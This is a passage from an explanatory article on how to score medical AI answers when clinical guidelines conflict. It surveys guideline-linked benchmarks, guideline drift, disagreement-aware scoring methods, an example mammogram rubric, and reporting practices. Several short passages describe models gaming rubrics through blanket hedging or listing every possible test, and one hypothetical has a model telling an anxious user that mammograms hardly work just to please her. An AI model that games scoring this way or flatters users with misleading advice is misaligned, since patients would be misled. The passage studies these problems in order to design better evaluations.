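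Under this proposal, each criterion would link to a specific version of a guideline and count for more when the evidence behind it has a higher GRADE rating. An override would change the criteria when a patient's circumstances make the usual advice unsuitable. Physicians would stay involved, and the scoring would later take patients' results into account.

The invented rubric for the 42-year-old can show the effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criterion keeps its full weight when the certainty of the evidence is high, three-quarters when it is moderate, half when it is low and a quarter when it is very low. Answer B tells her to start now without asking about her family.

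| Criterion | Source | Old weight | Certainty | New weight | Answer B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a mammogram every two years, starting now | USPSTF, April 2024 | 1.0 | Moderate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explains false alarms | USPSTF, April 2024 | 0.7 | High | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Asks about family history | A physician | 0.7 | Not rated | 0.70 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | A physician | 0.3 | Not rated | 0.30 | 0.30 |
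| **Total** | | | | **2.45** | **1.75** |

Answer B scores 1.75/2.45, or 0.71. Answer A, which explains the disagreement and helps her decide, scores 0.69. Under the old weights B led by 0.74 to 0.63, so the new weights nearly close the gap. If the panel had rated the evidence for starting at 40 as low, which a careful panel could do, A would lead by 0.77 to 0.68. Training would then favor A instead of B, even though the answers and the trials were the same.

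Weighting criteria by the certainty of the evidence is still an improvement, because a model gains less from repeating poorly supported advice. But a developer would also need to consider the strength of the recommendation. Certainty alone would reward a model for pressing the extra lung cancer chemotherapy on everyone, although many patients would reasonably refuse it, and would give emergency treatment for a brain bleed a fraction of the weight it deserves.

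Overrides reintroduce expert opinion, because someone has to write them and two physicians might write them differently. If the woman mentions a lump, a criterion about having it examined promptly should replace the one about routine screening. If the nearest mammography machine is a day's travel away, the right change is less obvious, and no American guideline is likely to specify it.

### Two guidelines of equal rank

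Four benchmarks now resemble what Mutisya and colleagues proposed. *GAPS* builds its questions around one American lung cancer guideline. CPGBench, by Tan and colleagues, covers thousands of guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links each medical criterion to a passage in a particular version of a document. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, uses BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that summarizes guidelines and other evidence for doctors.

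| Benchmark | Material | If two equally ranked sources conflict |
|---|---|---|
| *GAPS*, October 2025 | 92 questions, 1,691 criteria | Software records the conflict and prefers evidence on similar patients, with no stated tiebreaker after that |
| Tan and colleagues, March 2026 | 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines | Each recommendation is the correct answer to its own question |
| Zhao and colleagues, November 2026 | 1,536 questions, 6,411 criteria | Experts decide |
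| Bergamaschi and colleagues, November 2026 | 4,561 patient scenarios from 436 summaries | American and international patients have separate answer keys, and the publisher's editors settle the rest |

The software in *GAPS* writes its criteria by searching guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomized trials and observational studies. This order helps when a guideline contradicts a small study, but not when two guidelines contradict each other. Such conflicts should seldom arise in *GAPS* because its library consists of one guideline and the papers behind it, traced back through three rounds of citations. A version built around the USPSTF's advice on mammograms would probably reward answers that recommend starting at 40, while one built around the American College of Physicians' advice would probably reward answers that recommend waiting, even though both could trace every criterion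 to its source.

Seven of the 92 questions deal with gaps or conflicts in the evidence, such as how to manage a suspicious lung nodule during pregnancy. On these seven, GPT-5 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.68 on questions where the evidence supported a clear decision, and the other four models scored below 0.35. The models may reason badly under uncertainty, as *GAPS* concludes, but the criteria are also less reliable on these questions because the software had to construct an answer that the guideline doesn't contain. Seven questions is also a small sample, and all five models date from 2025.

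Zhao and colleagues sort their sources into three tiers. Tier A contains current national and international evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents. Tier B contains peer-reviewed consensus statements, and tier C contains textbooks and hospitals' validated procedures. Higher tiers take priority, but guidelines from the USPSTF and the American College of Physicians would presumably both be in tier A. When sources in the same tier conflict, the team compares the patients each source covers, the conditions it sets and what it recommends. Independent experts settle whatever remains unclear.

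So expert opinion again settles real disputes. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals developed the criteria, and two of them ruled on the disputed ones. The advantage over HealthBench is that outsiders could inspect the choice, because the record behind each criterion can include the issuing body, version, region, certainty and wording of the source. The choice still isn't neutral, since the library consists mostly of Chinese guidelines. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an answer based on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit.

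Bergamaschi and colleagues handle differences between countries better. One of their 731 paired scenarios concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. The American edition recommends a statin for nearly everyone with diabetes from age 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk. The international edition follows NICE, which offers one routinely at a risk of 10% or more. The test therefore expects a statin in the American version and no routine statin in the international one, and each answer is correct for its own health system.

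Having separate answer keys for each country doesn't resolve disagreements between guidelines within one country. The editors of BMJ Best Practice choose between those guidelines, and they add expert opinion where evidence is scarce or ambiguous. Bergamaschi and colleagues list this reliance on a single publisher as a limitation. Using one publisher makes the test consistent, but a model could lose points for correctly following an American society whose guideline the editors didn't choose.

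CPGBench is the most exposed to conflicts, because Tan and colleagues describe no step for reconciling guidelines. If the USPSTF's and the College's advice on mammograms both became test questions, a model that consistently followed one body would fail the other body's question. A model that named both positions might pass both, because the judge only checks whether a reply contains the recommendation. Naming both is good behavior for mammograms, but the same scoring would also reward a model for listing every possible treatment.

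Criteria can also be based on outdated advice. Tan and colleagues collected guidelines from 2015 to August 2025 and removed those that the publisher had marked as archived, but kept any whose status the website didn't give. A model could therefore lose points for following the newer version of a guideline if the older one was still in the collection.

### Reciting a guideline and using it

Tests tied to published guidelines reveal failures that exam questions miss. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, ten models answered 97.5% to 99.7% of multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. When a short case stated the clinical problem, they earned 29% to 66% of the available points. When they received a full laboratory report and had to find the problem themselves, they earned 18% to 45%.

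Part of that drop comes from a strict scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned on answers with no safety-critical error}}{\text{points available on all questions}}$$

Suppose a model earns 8 out of 10 points on one question and 9 out of 10 on another, but misuses a key threshold in the second answer. The second answer then gets zero, so the model scores 8/20, or 40%, instead of 85%. This rule prevents a model from making up for a dangerous mistake with thorough advice elsewhere. But the listed errors were uncommon, so the rule can't explain most of the drop.

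On the laboratory reports, the models earned an average of 77% of the points for noticing the relevant abnormal results, but only 16.5% of the points for matching those results to the right evidence. The evidence criteria required an answer to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the models were asked only for an interpretation, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. Every model scored higher for applying a rule, averaging 36.6%, than for stating it with its source.

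Tan and colleagues found a similar weakness in eight models, which could name the guideline behind only 4% to 30% of the recommendations, far fewer than they recognized or gave unprompted. A patient can look up a named source, which is especially useful when guidelines conflict. But a test should score naming the source separately from the advice, so that a developer can tell whether a model gave the wrong treatment or just left out a title.

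Tan and colleagues also used a language model to pick out 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within days. All eight models followed these less often than the full set. GPT-5's rate was 61.3%, compared with 63.2% on the full set, and the weakest model's was 16.7%, compared with 21.8%. Few of these recommendations are likely to be matters of taste, so even a test that can't handle disputes can find errors worth fixing.

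Linking criteria to guidelines also doesn't remove the judge's influence. In one case, a guideline recommended a specific drug for a rare eye cancer. GPT-4o's reply mentioned only that "immunotherapy" might be an option, and the judge gave it credit because the drug is an immunotherapy. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly (kappa between 0.48 and 0.69), even though they had the same criteria and sources.

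### When the guidance changes

Medical advice changes quickly enough to make a fixed answer key unreliable. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of the American edition of BMJ Best Practice. The editors had revised 283 of its 354 topics, and 140 of those revisions substantively changed the clinical advice. That is about 40% of all the topics in nine months, although a topic counts even if only one threshold changed.

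A small change to a guideline can reverse the advice for an individual. In 2025 the ACC/AHA guideline on high blood pressure adopted a new risk calculator and lowered the ten-year risk at which doctors should prescribe drugs for mildly raised pressure from 10% to 7.5%. A 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%, who would have received only advice on diet and exercise under the old rule, should now also get a drug. A model that recommended the drug would fail a test written in 2024.

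Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced ConflictMedQA, an early attempt to measure how models handle such changes, in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a conflicting "outdated" version of each. They then used a language model to turn each current and "outdated" recommendation into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Most scenarios added a social factor or a source of bias, such as a patient who had already diagnosed himself. The models being tested had to endorse the current advice and reject the conflicting version.

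GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. A large model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B, endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. Both were agreeing with most of what they saw. Wu and colleagues also counted contradictions, as a share of the pairs in which a model endorsed at least one version:

$$\text{conflict ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs with both versions endorsed}}{\text{pairs with at least one version endorsed}}$$

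Even the most consistent of the seven models had a ratio of 0.34, so it accepted both incompatible recommendations in about a third of these pairs.

These scores don't show how well the models told old guidelines from new ones, because the "outdated" versions may not match anything a panel ever issued. The researchers made them by changing an age limit, a diagnostic threshold, a treatment or the strength of a recommendation. A model may have accepted a made-up version because it sounded reasonable. Real outdated advice could be harder to reject, since years of web pages and textbooks repeat it. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

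A model can have the correct text and still accept altered advice. Wu and colleagues gave the models a library containing only the current recommendations, with a search that found the right one 92% of the time. Every model became more likely to endorse current advice, but the conflict ratio for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.45 to 0.70. With the same library and additional training to prefer current recommendations, its ratio fell to 0.26.

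The newer test by Bergamaschi and colleagues uses real revisions. It includes 630 scenarios in which the advice had changed, and seven Gemini models answered them with different kinds of help. The table gives the approximate average share of answers that followed the correct advice, including answers to the scenarios that differ by region.

| What the models had | Recently changed advice | American patients | International patients |
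|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 71% | 69% | 58% |
| Web search | 76% | 69% | 62% |
| The correct BMJ summary | 86% | 82% | 77% |

Current models often fall back on the old advice, and web search corrects this only slightly. A search can miss a recent revision or return older pages alongside it. Giving models the current edition helps much more, but giving them the old one lowered all seven models' scores below what they had reached with no help. A developer who maintains a guideline library but forgets to update it could end up with a worse model than if they had no library.

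The models had each patient's region, so a missing location doesn't explain the lower international scores. Some answers included British details, such as calling 999 for an ambulance, but applied American thresholds. Such an answer would look local to a patient in Leeds. A behavior rule to "use the guidance for the user's country" is therefore not enough, and the developer should also supply the text of that guidance.

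A short excerpt works better than a whole document. On the main set of 3,200 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the advice 83.1% of the time without help, 92.4% with the full summary and 96.2% with only the relevant section. In one scenario, a patient with back pain had a weak foot, a sign of nerve damage that calls for an immediate MRI. The model usually ordered the scan when given the excerpt, but with the full document it usually put the scan off because it applied the rule for simple back pain that has lasted less than six weeks.

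These results cover only Google's smaller Flash models, and Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. Larger models may retain recent guideline changes better, but they would still need outside information about any change made after their training ended.

### The patient the guideline didn't foresee

Kaul and Khurshid object to tying the criteria to guidelines at all. Guideline panels write general professional standards that busy people can follow, so their decision trees have to be simple. Panels also take years to finish a document and update it infrequently. Kaul and Khurshid argue that a test based on such texts can't detect when an answer is better than the guideline.

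The main example comes from a published case. An 87-year-old woman with heart disease had swollen feet, an unsteady gait and trouble keeping up with her pills. She was taking diltiazem, which slows the heart and can cause swelling. She was also taking furosemide, which drained the fluid but lowered her potassium, and she took potassium as well. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which someone mistakes a drug's side effect for a disease and prescribes another drug to treat it.

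Her physician replaced the diltiazem with a drug better suited to her weakening heart and reduced the furosemide. He also switched another of her drugs to a once-daily form. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors that bases its answers on guidelines and published research, recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs, a plan it described as "guideline-directed." Two versions of ChatGPT for medical users also missed the cascade, although they recognized that she was struggling to take her pills.

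A rubric built from heart failure guidelines could easily give the longer prescription a higher score. But the case doesn't prove that the guidelines were at fault. American heart failure guidelines already advise against diltiazem in patients whose hearts pump as weakly as hers did, so a tool that applied them fully should have flagged the drug. It is also a single case, and doctors are more likely to publish an unusual decision when it works.

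Kaul and Khurshid describe a similar problem with drug labels, which exist to limit what manufacturers may claim. In another published case, a cystic fibrosis drug ended a 28-year-old woman's repeated attacks of pancreatitis. A Google model checked a test question about her against the drug's label and accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When it also received the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty." The model could reason about the case, but its instructions had told it to treat the label as authoritative, and the label was the wrong document for this question.

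Bergamaschi and colleagues partly concede this, calling strict adherence "an imperfect proxy for clinical quality." In their study, nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios. Only 50.5% of the plans fully followed BMJ Best Practice, though just 2% contained a dangerous error. Most of the shortfall came from omissions, often in specialist cases outside the doctors' usual work. After the doctors saw an AI model's suggestions, full adherence rose to 70%. Some of that increase is probably better care, but a doctor may also leave out a test because it costs money or can wait until the next visit. A model loses nothing by listing every test, and a guideline-based rubric will usually give it the points.

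### Could patients' outcomes replace guidelines?

Kaul and Khurshid would rather judge models by what happened to real patients. They propose training models on long-term medical records, which show what treatment people received and how they did afterward, then testing whether the models can predict the results of randomized trials. Among 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, they found only 16 reusable tests about treatment that relied on real outcomes.

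This would help most with factual disputes. A developer who watched for new trials such as REDUCE-AMI, which weakened the case for routinely giving beta-blockers to some heart attack patients, could review the affected criteria before any panel met.

Records alone can mislead because people who receive a treatment differ from people who don't, a problem called confounding. A model trained on records from the 1990s would probably have repeated doctors' mistake about hormones and heart disease, and a test based on the same records would have marked that answer correct.

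Even the choice of outcome can make a mammogram appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a woman will die of breast cancer at 60 whatever anyone does. If she finds a lump at 55, she survives five years after her diagnosis, but if a mammogram finds the cancer at 51, she survives nine. A model rewarded for longer survival after diagnosis would learn to recommend screening, even though it wouldn't have lengthened her life.

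Important outcomes are also missing from the records. No hospital database shows which of the treated cancers would never have caused harm. Records show a false alarm as an extra scan or biopsy, but they may not include the weeks of worry. Patients move or change insurers, and hospitals record the same event in different ways. Kaul and Khurshid accept that most medical databases aren't ready for large-scale training, and they propose a gradual shift over several years.

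Kaul and Khurshid want to use randomized trials for testing because they avoid confounding. They acknowledge that trials can be too small, lose participants or exclude typical patients, but argue that researchers can often correct for such flaws. However, these corrections can't make imprecise data precise. The pooled mammogram trials of women aged 39 to 49 have a wide margin of error. Their results are consistent with both a model that predicts a 15% cut in breast cancer deaths and one that predicts no effect, so they can't be used to determine which model to trust.

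Better data could eventually narrow that margin, but a developer who trains on outcomes still has to combine them into one reward. For mammograms, that means choosing a single number of false alarms to count as equal to one death. If that number were above the break-even point of about 460 calculated earlier, training would push the model to tell every woman in her 40s to start now, and if it were lower, to tell them all to wait.

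## How should an answer to a disputed question be scored?

A developer can score answers to a disputed question without choosing a side, but first has to find out why the experts disagree. One of them may have made a mistake, or both may hold a defensible view. Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI scribe, software that writes up a patient's visit. Suppose the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. The note either includes that instruction or it doesn't, so if two reviewers disagree about that, one has misread it. But careful clinicians can differ on whether the note is complete enough, and a test should keep both opinions.

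The 42-year-old's question about mammograms involves both kinds of disagreement. Anyone can look up the USPSTF's advice to check that an answer reports it correctly, but they can't look up whether she should start screening now.

### Mistake or opinion?

The cause of a disagreement isn't always obvious. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on matching cancer drugs to a tumor's genetics, one oncologist agreed with the answer key on all 50 cases and another on only 34. The second oncologist chose "insufficient information" for one of the ten cases with that label in the key. This oncologist may have made a different clinical judgment, or may have answered out of habit as they would in the clinic instead of following the study's definitions.

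Asking people to explain their answers helps to separate real variation from error. For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people decided whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and explained each decision. They later judged whether the explanations were valid. A label counts as real variation if it has a valid explanation, and as an error otherwise. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the second round came two months after the first, so the four were less likely to be defending decisions they had just made.

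Physicians could do the same. If one of them rejects "wait until 50" because she thinks every American body recommends starting at 40, her colleagues can correct her. If she rejects it because she would tolerate 400 false alarms to prevent one death, they will probably accept her reason, even if they would choose differently.

When the disagreement comes from a mistake, the reviewers settle on a corrected label, and the AI judge has to match it. Overall agreement is a poor measure of whether it does. In an invented example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, passing five unsafe ones and failing five safe ones. What matters more is its sensitivity:

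$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{unsafe notes the judge caught}}{\text{all unsafe notes}}$$

A judge's agreement rate can be 90% whether it catches 45 of 50 unsafe notes or none of five. In one evaluation of pediatric advice, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe when they had to choose between pass and fail.

When clinicians' disagreement is defensible, there is no single correct mark for the judge to match. The judge's marks should fall within the range of the clinicians' marks. The developer should also report where in that range they fall, because training with a judge as strict as the strictest clinician would produce a different model from training with one as lenient as the most lenient. To find the range, several clinicians have to apply the same rubric to the same answers without seeing one another's marks or the judge's.

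Many studies use a majority vote instead. Zhao and colleagues compared their AI judge with the majority of three physicians and got a macro-F1 of 0.930, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference built from their colleagues' marks. That is a good result, but a majority vote records a 2–1 split as if it were unanimous, so the score can't show how the judge handles answers on which physicians disagree.

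### Scoring a 60–40 split

Most alternatives to a majority vote come from research on language, where people often disagree about whether a sentence is ironic or offensive. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that tests should account for such disagreement. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues) reviews ways to train models without assuming one correct label. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that much of what researchers discard as noise is real variation.

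Suppose a developer asks ten physicians whether a 42-year-old woman at average risk should start mammograms now. Six say yes, and four say she should wait. One model always answers that she should start, another always answers that she should wait, and a third gives the 60–40 split and names a medical body on each side. The developer could score these answers in five ways.

**Majority label.** The answer gets 1 if it matches the most popular opinion and 0 if it doesn't.

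**Acceptable answers.** The developer lists every defensible answer, and any of them gets 1.

**Partial credit.** The score depends on how many experts gave the same answer as the model ($n_a$), compared with how many gave the most popular one ($n_{\max}$):

$$s = \frac{n_a}{n_{\max}}$$

This formula comes from the script concordance test, an exam in which medical trainees judge how new information affects a diagnosis or plan. *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* gives the calculation.

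**Distribution.** Here $p_k$ is the share of experts who hold position $k$, and $q_k$ is the share that the model assigns to it:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The sum is the Manhattan distance, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues used in a competition on predicting how people disagree (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). The model whose answer is always to start scores 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6.

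Scoring by separate criteria gives an answer one point each for correct facts, correct attribution and fit to the user, then divides the total by three. In this example, all three models state the benefits and harms correctly, and none asks the woman what matters to her.

| Method | Says to start (majority) | Says to wait (minority) | Reports the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
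| Acceptable answers | 1 | 1 | 1, if the list allows "either" |
| Partial credit | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Distribution | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Separate criteria | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Scoring against the majority label gives the most informative model a zero. Scoring against a list of acceptable answers avoids that, but it gives full marks to a model that tells every woman to wait, so training would not push the model to mention the other view. A list suits questions that need a single choice, such as how soon to see a doctor, where neighboring levels of urgency can both be reasonable.

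The distribution score depends on where the developer gets q, even though it looks ideal for the third model. If q comes from repeated runs, a model that answers "start" in six runs and "wait" in four also scores 1. Each woman would then hear only one view, chosen by chance.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, use three terms from earlier work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build models that respect more than one set of values. Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism means adapting to a perspective on request, and distributional pluralism means matching the spread of opinion in a population. The researchers gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. Twelve models then answered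 each dilemma ten times, typically giving the same recommendation at least nine times. Their answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided physicians than on the rest.

Those models failed the distributional standard. But a patient is better off with a model that answers consistently than with one that picks an answer at random, provided the consistent model also tells her about the other view. The study made models choose between two options, so it can't show how often they mention the other view in ordinary use, though their explanations frequently acknowledged values on both sides.

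Distribution scores can also favor compromises that no expert supports. For ordered answers, the competition used the Wasserstein distance, which *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines as the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose six physicians choose 40 as the starting age and four choose 50. A model that always answers 40 is off by an average of four years, one that always answers 45 is off by five, and one that always answers 50 is off by six. The answer 45 therefore scores better than the minority's answer of 50, although no physician chose it.

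Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, compare a model with several experts at once. Seven resident physicians and several models each listed three possible diagnoses for 360 medical chats. In its averaged form, the score is:

$$R = \frac{\text{average agreement between the model and each expert}}{\text{average agreement between pairs of experts}}$$

A score above 1 means that the model agrees with the experts more often than they agree with one another. Among the ten physicians in the mammogram example, 21 of the 45 pairs agree, or 0.47. A model that sides with the majority agrees with six of the ten, so it scores 0.60/0.47, or about 1.29. A model that sides with the minority scores 0.86. A model that always picks the most popular answer never scores below 1, so a high score doesn't show that the model is better at medicine than the experts.

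*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates clear cases from disputed ones. Five emergency physicians judged how soon the person in each of 667 cases needed care. In 217 cases they agreed little more than they would have by chance, so the researchers kept the spread of opinion instead of a single label. None of the 12 models closely matched that spread. An expert who reviewed 20 of the most divided cases agreed with the panel's median answer in only six, which suggests that a single label would have been close to arbitrary. Some of the spread probably comes from missing details, as in HealthBench, rather than from different schools of thought.

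For the mammogram question, separate criteria are the best choice. They don't reward either side for being popular, and a developer can see which part of an answer failed.

### A rubric for the mammogram question

The rubric and answers below are an illustration. The 42-year-old says that she lives in Chicago and asks whether she should have a mammogram.

Answer A:

> Guidelines on this differ, and every woman is different. Talk to your doctor about what is right for you.

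Answer B:

> Yes, start now and go every two years. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends this because it expects the earlier start to prevent some deaths. If 1,000 women start at 40 instead of 50, about one more avoids dying of breast cancer.

Answer C:

> You could reasonably start now or wait. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends starting at 40 because it expects that to prevent about one death for every 1,000 women who start then instead of at 50. The American College of Physicians recommends routine mammograms from 50 because in your 40s the harms may outweigh an uncertain benefit. More than a third of women who have a mammogram every two years for ten years get a false alarm. How much would a false alarm bother you?

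| Criterion | Group | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct figure for deaths prevented | Facts | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a correct figure for false alarms | Facts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Names a body that supports starting now, with its reason | Attribution | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Names a body that supports waiting, with its reason | Attribution | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks about family history | Fit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
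| Asks how she feels about false alarms | Fit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Score** | | **12** | **0%** | **33%** | **83%** |

A full version would also subtract points for false claims and check for the warning about lumps and other symptoms.

A developer can check the rubric for bias by reversing an answer's recommendation. If Answer B told her to wait until 50, cited the American College of Physicians and its reason, and kept the same figure, it should still score 33%. If the score changes, the rubric or the judge favors one side. The rubric invented at the beginning would fail this check because of its line about starting now.

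Answer B contains accurate information that she could use, so giving it no points would be too harsh here. Some developers may still prefer to withhold all points unless an answer names both positions. *ClinConsensus* has a similar rule. It gives an answer no credit until it meets 10 of its 30 criteria, roughly the average number met by answers that physicians wrote themselves.

### Changing one detail

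Testing whether a model adapts to the person takes at least two conversations. A developer can ask the same question in each with one detail changed, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did with their paired American and international scenarios.

| Change to the question | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago becomes Leeds | Which screening program covers her, and from what age | What earlier screening can gain and cost |
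| "False alarms would terrify me" becomes "False alarms wouldn't bother me" | Which option the model says suits her better | The figures and each body's position |
| She adds "Just tell me what to do" | The model recommends one option | It still says that the other is reasonable |
| Emily becomes Maria | Nothing | The whole substance of the answer |

The right-hand column matters because a model can adapt its answer too much to the person asking. It might tell a woman who fears false alarms that mammograms hardly work, which would please but mislead her.

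The developer should report separately how often the answer changed when it should have and how often it changed when it shouldn't. A model that ignores the user does badly on the first measure and well on the second. Running each question several times unchanged gives a baseline. If the recommendation flips in 5% of identical reruns, a 5% flip rate between Emily and Maria doesn't show that the model treats them differently.

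### Does this reward hedging?

A model could learn that "experts disagree" is always a safe reply. Medical educators have measured a similar problem in the script concordance test, where answers range from −2 to +2 and 0 means that the new information makes no difference. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated that answering 0 to every question on a radiation oncology test would score 52.2%, slightly more than the 51.6% that medical students averaged by taking it honestly. Random guessing would have scored 35.8%.

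Answering 0 to every question worked because 0 was the expert panel's most common answer to about a quarter of them. When the researchers removed all but six of those questions, the all-zero score fell to 34.4%, while the real examinees' average fell only to 51.7%. The drawback is that the removed questions tested whether a doctor can recognize irrelevant information.

The mammogram rubric gives no points for empty hedging, such as Answer A's statement that guidelines differ, because every criterion requires something specific. But a model could still learn to name two professional bodies and recite figures on every topic. To prevent this, a developer should include many questions on which the guidelines agree and deduct points for inventing a dispute. The 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours needs to be told to go to the emergency department, so an answer that surveys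 opinions instead should fail.

Models can also be overconfident. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced 750 script concordance questions for testing them. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents because they were overconfident. A test for hedging alone would have missed this overconfidence, though newer models may do better.

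Some women would still prefer Answer B because it is short and clear, but the rubric gives that preference no weight until they ask for a recommendation.

### What to report

One overall score can hide which guideline a model follows when guidelines conflict. Suppose two models answer a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 20 of which are disputes between the USPSTF and the American College of Physicians.

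| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 80 agreed questions | 72 | 76 |
| Matches the USPSTF on 20 disputed questions | 16 | 8 |
| Matches the College on the same 20 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total with the USPSTF's answers as the key** | **88** | **84** |
| **Total with the College's answers as the key** | **76** | **88** |

Model X wins under one defensible answer key and loses under the other, although Model Y is better on the questions with an agreed answer. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend reporting results separately for agreed and contested cases, because otherwise a model may score high only because it sides with one group of physicians. A developer should also recalculate the ranking under each defensible key and say whether the order changes. Linzmayer and colleagues ran a related check by leaving out each source of cases in turn and by giving every level of urgency equal weight,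 and their rankings stayed largely the same.

The report should also include the number of experts. If six of ten randomly chosen physicians favor starting now, the true share among their colleagues could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. According to Lubarsky and colleagues, high-stakes script concordance tests need at least 15 panel members, and reliability suffers badly below 10. A distribution score based on two or three physicians therefore means very little.

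Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a long list of things to report about an AI judge. For disputed questions, these matter most:

- the judge's exact version and instructions
- for each criterion, whether disagreement between clinicians counts as an error or a defensible difference, and how the developer set the reference label
- the clinicians' original marks, before anyone resolved their disagreements
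- how many failures the judge missed, with the counts and not only a percentage
- a random check of answers that the judge passed, by reviewers who don't know its verdict

The judge's instructions can affect a score more than the model being judged does. In one audit of three commercial AI scribes, rewording the instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

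Current practice falls well short of this list. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review that included 49 health studies with AI judges. In 13 of those studies, no human expert checked the judge, and the rest used a median of three experts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 medical benchmarks and found that they systematically neglect models' ability to recognize uncertainty.
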